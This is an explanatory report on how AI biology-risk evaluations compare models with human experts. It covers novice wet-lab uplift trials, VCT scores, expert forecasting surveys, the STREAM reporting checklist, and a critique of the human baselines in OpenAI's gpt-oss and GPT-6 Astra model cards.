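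The 41% probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the result suggests that much of the problem was getting good answers rather than acting on them. This matters for prediction because each model release improves the advice but not the user's lab skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that future trials could find a larger benefit.

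Their analysis also includes a case where models lacked skills that people with expert scores usually have. The best models of mid-2025 outscored virologists on VCT's hard troubleshooting questions, but the models in the trial often gave poor advice on a routine step that VCT doesn't test.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was less reassuring. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely as people with only the web to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The institute also said its internal studies had found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The result on plans fits the pattern of large gains on written tasks. The significance of the laboratory result depends on how people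 with only the web would have done, since Active Site's web-only group also had some successes.

Active Site has planned a follow-up trial. In May 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that it was due later that year, but no results seem to be public yet. For now, the best laboratory evidence concerns models that scored about 44% on VCT, while current models score around 60%.

### How much weight a test deserves

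An essay by SecureBio ranks four kinds of evidence on AI and biological risk from weakest to strongest: arguments from first principles, tests of models, laboratory trials with people, and actual attacks or near misses. It compares tests of models to the cell experiments that come before clinical trials of a drug. The tests are cheaper and quicker than trials with people, and developers can repeat them for every new model.

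The comparison with drugs is apt, but it also counts against tests, since many drugs that work on cells fail in people. But a regulator can make a drug company wait for a trial in people, whereas AI developers usually don't wait for comparable evidence. SecureBio argues that critics who insist on stronger evidence rarely consider the risks of waiting for it. Evidence from an actual attack would come too late, and investigators might still struggle to prove that the attacker needed AI.

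SecureBio has an interest in persuading people that tests are worth having, though it ranks its own product below laboratory trials. One of the trial's authors reaches a similar position in a piece for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The author argues that scores alone can no longer rule out danger, because models now outscore experts on most biology tests. They propose running a trial about every six months and using the results to check what test scores mean, while developers keep testing every model in between. This would work only for releases that a company can reverse, because a model can't be withdrawn after a bad result once people have downloaded it.

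Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

SecureBio suggests a way to keep each trial's results useful for longer. Researchers would search the trial's records for points where a model's advice misled people, then write test questions about those points. If the models that did well on the new questions also helped people more in the next trial, evaluators could use the questions as a cheap substitute for laboratory trials. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", after the blood markers that researchers use to predict whether a vaccine will protect someone.

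An expert score can't yet play that role. The only large trial so far tested models at roughly one level of ability, so nobody can yet say how laboratory success changes with VCT scores. A second trial with current models would allow a comparison. If novices finished the laboratory work no more often with a model that scores 60% than with one that scores 44%, VCT would look like a poor predictor of this kind of danger, regardless of how virologists score.

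### From a test result to a probability

Without enough trials, researchers can ask people to guess the risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The experts' median answer for the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a model could match the best virologist team on VCT by early 2026.

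Unlike a percentile, the survey links an expert baseline to a consequence. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, means 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, or more if the typical epidemic of this kind would be larger. The skilled forecasters' smaller increase gives 320. A developer could compare either number with the benefits of a release or the cost of safeguards.

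But the estimates are opinions about an event nobody has ever seen, so the experts have had no chance to learn from how earlier forecasts turned out. Most of them also thought models wouldn't match the best team until after 2030, but the researchers found that o3 could already do so in April 2025. Since these experts misjudged how fast the models would progress, they may have misjudged the effects of that progress as well.

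The 1.5% also isn't quite an estimate of what the test result would cause, because part of the rise may reflect everything else such models could do. To imagine the result by early 2026, someone who expected it after 2030 has to imagine AI advancing much faster than they thought. This reading fits the survey's other answers, in which several quite different abilities raised the median by a similar amount, as if the experts were responding more to AI being very capable than to virology troubleshooting in particular.

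The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on a written test, even though the first would surely be more dangerous. This may mean little, since medians from a group of 46 are noisy enough to come out in the wrong order, but it does suggest that the figures show only the rough size of the risk.

Safeguards changed the experts' estimates more than most of the AI abilities did. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts apparently thought that most of the extra danger was avoidable, even with very capable models.

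In a later study by the institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of the Active Site trial before they knew the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of the web-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The group is small, but VCT's baseline also comes from virologists, and those surveyed seem to have badly overestimated what a beginner can do in a laboratory. They may have forgotten how hard the basics were to learn.

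Experts in one survey underestimated how soon models would do well on VCT, and experts in the other overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help novices in the laboratory. Both errors would make sense if test scores and laboratory success are less closely related than experts assumed.

After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without, the median would be 0.7%. Individual estimates varied widely, though. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more.

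## Checking a published claim that a model beats experts

Most readers meet an expert comparison as one sentence in a company's report. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with its downloadable gpt-oss models, has a typical example about 350 virology questions from SecureBio: "All models score above the average human baseline (40%)." That is presumably true, but readers can't tell from this sentence who the humans were, which questions they answered or how they were scored.

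In the same month, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a 28-point checklist of what a developer should report. Five of the points concern the comparison with people. The team revised the checklist after comments from 23 outside experts, some of whom worked at AI companies.

### What a developer should report

If a developer compares a model with people, three of STREAM's points apply. Each sets minimum requirements for partial credit and a longer list of requirements for full credit.

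| Point | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the test | Number of people, their fields, and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and anything that could have biased the sample |
| How they scored | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The uncertainty in it, the reason for choosing it, and any differences between the human test and the model's |
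| Testing conditions | Time allowed and resources available | What motivated people, how long they usually spent on a question, and any problems |

In STREAM's invented sample answer, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. They spend 7.5 minutes on a typical question, and 14 of them rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. A developer could truthfully say that a model scoring 70% beat the average expert, but readers could see that 70% is inside the interval and that the lead might be luck.

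A developer with no human score should give a reason and offer some other reference point. McCaslin and colleagues accept cost, law and safety as reasons. They also accept that human scores wouldn't be informative, for example because weaker models already score far above the experts. Developers can now fairly make that argument about VCT, but they need supporting evidence to get full credit.

The other reference point can be a stronger model, if the developer's own isn't among the leaders, or the judgment of an expert panel. In STREAM's made-up example, eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds of discussion that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is very concerning. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing only with other models can lead to the ratchet described earlier.

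A STREAM assessment counts only information in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the paper that introduced the test. Developers can withhold sensitive details if an independent body confirms them. STREAM also assesses the reporting, not the test, so a developer who had three undergraduates rush through the questions in ten minutes could get full credit by describing this accurately, and readers would then know to ignore the comparison.

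### The expert scores in the gpt-oss model card

OpenAI gives human scores for four biology tests in the text of the gpt-oss card. A dash means the test's entry doesn't include the information.

| Test | People | Qualifications | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | – | – | 40% (average) |
| ProtocolQA, short answer, 108 questions | 19 | PhD and over a year of laboratory work | 42% (median), 54% ("consensus") |
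| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | – | PhD | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | PhD | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

None of the four entries covers recruitment, how OpenAI motivated the participants, how much time they had, what they could look up, or the uncertainty in the human score. The virology entry therefore meets only the minimum for scores. The ProtocolQA entry is the most complete, but it would still get no credit for testing conditions.

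Web access matters for ProtocolQA because its questions come from published protocols. When models could browse, OpenAI blocked a list of sites and checked for cheating. If the scientists could search freely, they may have found the original protocols, which would make their scores too high for a fair comparison, but with no web access their scores would be too low. It isn't clear from the card which case is closer to what happened.

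The 54% has two conflicting labels. In the card it is the "consensus" expert score, but in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published alongside the card, it is the score of the expert at the 80th percentile. The second label is more plausible because scientists who write short answers in their own words rarely write the same thing, so there is no obvious most common answer to score. OpenAI also uses the 80th-percentile label for GPT-6 Astra.

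The median of 42% is easier to interpret, but it comes from only 19 people. For a group that size, the usual 94% interval for the median runs from the sixth-lowest score to the fourteenth-lowest, or roughly 33% to 51% if the scores are spread fairly evenly. None of the models in the card reached 42%. The uncertainty hardly matters for models well below 33%, but it would matter for one that scored 45%.

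On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the expert at the 80th percentile, but none matched the expert consensus score of 80%. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that all the models outperformed most experts or that none reached expert level. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting both expert scores, since a developer could have shaped the headline by reporting only one.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, a paper from OpenAI, gives some of the missing information. The tacit-knowledge experts needed a year of laboratory work, and the models in the paper took the same 52 TroubleshootingBench questions as the 12 experts. The paper also gives an approximate expert score of 20% on the long-form questions about biological threats. The card's written entry for those questions has no human score and does not explain why.

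Giving no credit for anything in a companion paper is reasonable, though it seems harsh. Few readers open both documents, and only those who do would notice that the 54% is labeled differently in each.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, and the card lists "Specified expert profiles and calculation of baselines in reporting" among the changes. That is partly true of ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, but the virology entry still has neither an expert profile nor a baseline calculation.

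### Why the virologists scored 40% on one test and 22.1% on another

The 40% looks inconsistent with the 22.1% that SecureBio reports for VCT. Both are scores for people answering SecureBio's virology questions, and in the companion paper OpenAI calls VCT "an updated version of the same evaluation". The 40% isn't necessarily an error, but a reader who took it for the VCT score would think virologists score nearly twice as high on the test as they do.

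The most likely explanation is the answer format. In April 2025, OpenAI tested o3 and o1 on an early version of SecureBio's questions that had one right answer each. An October 2025 audit by three of STREAM's authors, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compares those results with SecureBio's later multi-select results.

| Test-taker | Earlier version | Multi-select VCT | Drop |
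|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 44% | 15 points |
| o1 | 59% | 35% | 24 points |
| People | 40% | 22% | 18 points |

The human scores fell by more than one model's and less than the other's, which is what we would expect if the 40% came from the easier format and all-or-nothing scoring then lowered everyone's results. The easier format may also hide differences between models, since o3 and o1 tied on it but were nine points apart on the harder one.

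This isn't proof, because the 40% could also come from more lenient scoring of multi-select answers. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI calls the 350-question test multiple choice but doesn't specify whether a question could have several right answers.

A change in the questions can explain only part of the gap. Suppose the final 322 questions are the original 350 minus 28, and that everyone had answered all 350. A 40% average is 140 right answers. Even if people had got all 28 deleted questions right, they would still have 112 out of 322, or about 35%. The two sets may differ by more than deletions, but something else would still have to explain most of the drop.

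The 40% could also come from a stronger group of people, or from virologists who had more time or could choose their questions.

To settle this, OpenAI or SecureBio would have to publish how many people the 40% is based on, whether they were the VCT virologists, which questions each person answered, the answer format, the scoring rule and the time limit. If both the people and the format changed, these details wouldn't show how much each change contributed. Measuring that would require a few virologists to answer some questions in both formats.

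Mixing the two versions of the test inflates a model's lead. On the easier version, o3 scored 59% and people scored 40%, a lead of 19 points. On the harder version, VCT, o3 scored 43.8% and experts scored 22.1%, a lead of 22 points. Comparing o3's 59% on the easier version with the experts' 22.1% on the harder one gives a lead of 37 points.

Human and model scores from different versions of a test are easy to compare by mistake. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no human scores, so the audit added them to show what readers were missing. For the virology test, the available human score came from the multi-select version and Gemini's from the single-answer version. A caption in the audit discloses this, but anyone who copied the chart without the caption would pass on an exaggerated comparison.

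### The same questions for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published thirteen months after the gpt-oss card, does better on several of these points. It uses the final set of 322 VCT questions and a human score on the same multi-select test. It also shows how much refusals affect each result, which matters because human experts rarely refuse to answer.

The card still gives no reason for its choice of summary statistic, though STREAM calls for one, and on ProtocolQA the result depends on that choice. Astra's 41.4% (or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct) is clearly below the experts' 80th percentile of 54%, but level with or slightly above the median of 42% that OpenAI published in 2025. 108 questions and 19 scientists are too few to say with confidence whether Astra is better or worse than the median scientist.

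McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. Readers of the Astra card can't work this out, because the card leaves out how many thresholds a model has to cross to count as High.

OpenAI does better on its Critical tests, which have no human scores. It surveyed outside experts, which is close to the panel STREAM suggests as a substitute. It also admits that the thresholds are difficult to set, and full credit requires stating that kind of uncertainty.

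OpenAI's correction to Astra's World Class Bio score shows why reports should include testing conditions. The correction was small, but nobody outside OpenAI and SecureBio could have known from the scores alone that only Astra had web search.

### How often developers leave this out

The October 2025 audit is the main evidence on how well developers meet STREAM. It covers the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two of its authors usually scored each test separately, then settled their disagreements with the third. The companies could object before the audit was finished.

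At least one report met 16 of the 23 points at least partly, but individual entries did much worse. The best entry for o3, on ProtocolQA, at least partly met 11 of the 20 points that applied to it. The best for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. No report included an example question, a full account of how the developer prompted the model, or the results that would have disproved its conclusions.

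Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than those but not how it compared with experts. With human scores added, it outperformed experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the virology mismatch makes one of those comparisons unreliable. However, Gemini's report was the only one of the three with labelled confidence intervals for its virology results.

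The auditors helped write the standard they applied, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. They also chose reports that were already among the most detailed, which probably makes the industry look better than it was. All three reports predate STREAM, so the low scores don't show that the companies ignored it. The auditors' impression is that reporting has become more detailed since, and the Astra card fits that, but nobody seems to have repeated the audit on 2026 reports.

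Outside company reports, the evidence is less direct. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI tests on 46 good practices, one of which is reporting the level of human performance. Each practice could earn up to 15 points, with 10 for partly meeting it. The tests averaged almost 11 on the 14 design practices, which include the human score. They averaged only 5.6 on reporting statistical significance, and the makers of 14 of the 24 tests neither ran a model more than once nor reported any uncertainty in the results. Readers are therefore probably more likely to find a human score than a measure of how reliable the comparison is. However, the tests are general ones from 2024 or earlier, and the design average could hide a low score on the human comparison.

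Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited a much larger set of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They argue that readers can't fully interpret a result if the task calls for a human comparison and the paper has none. Their main figures concern other omissions. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of testing. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

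Both omissions can make experts look better or worse than they are compared with AI. A paper reporting that AI falls short of specialists may have tested a model that was already out of date. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the median paper in the audit used a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. The gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that gave a testing date and used a model with a score on the index, so the way the researchers estimated missing dates may explain part of the larger gap. They also used an AI model to read the papers, and it will have made some mistakes. Still, any claim that AI beats experts or falls short of them is about a particular model on a particular date.

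### Questions for an "above expert" headline

A reader with only ten minutes should start with the third question below, because the answers to the others matter much less if the people and the model took different tests.

1. How many people took the test, what had they worked on, and how did the developer find them?
2. Is the human score an average, a high percentile, the best individual or a consensus, and would the headline survive a different choice?
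3. Did the people and the model answer the same questions, in the same format and under the same scoring rule?
4. How uncertain are the two scores, and is the gap between them larger than that uncertainty?
5. How much time did the people have, what could they look up, and did they have a reason to try?
6. Which version of the model took the test, on what date, with what tools, and how did the evaluator score refusals?
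7. If the human score comes from an earlier paper, does that paper give the same number with the same label?
8. If there is no human score, what reason does the developer give, and what does it compare the model with instead?
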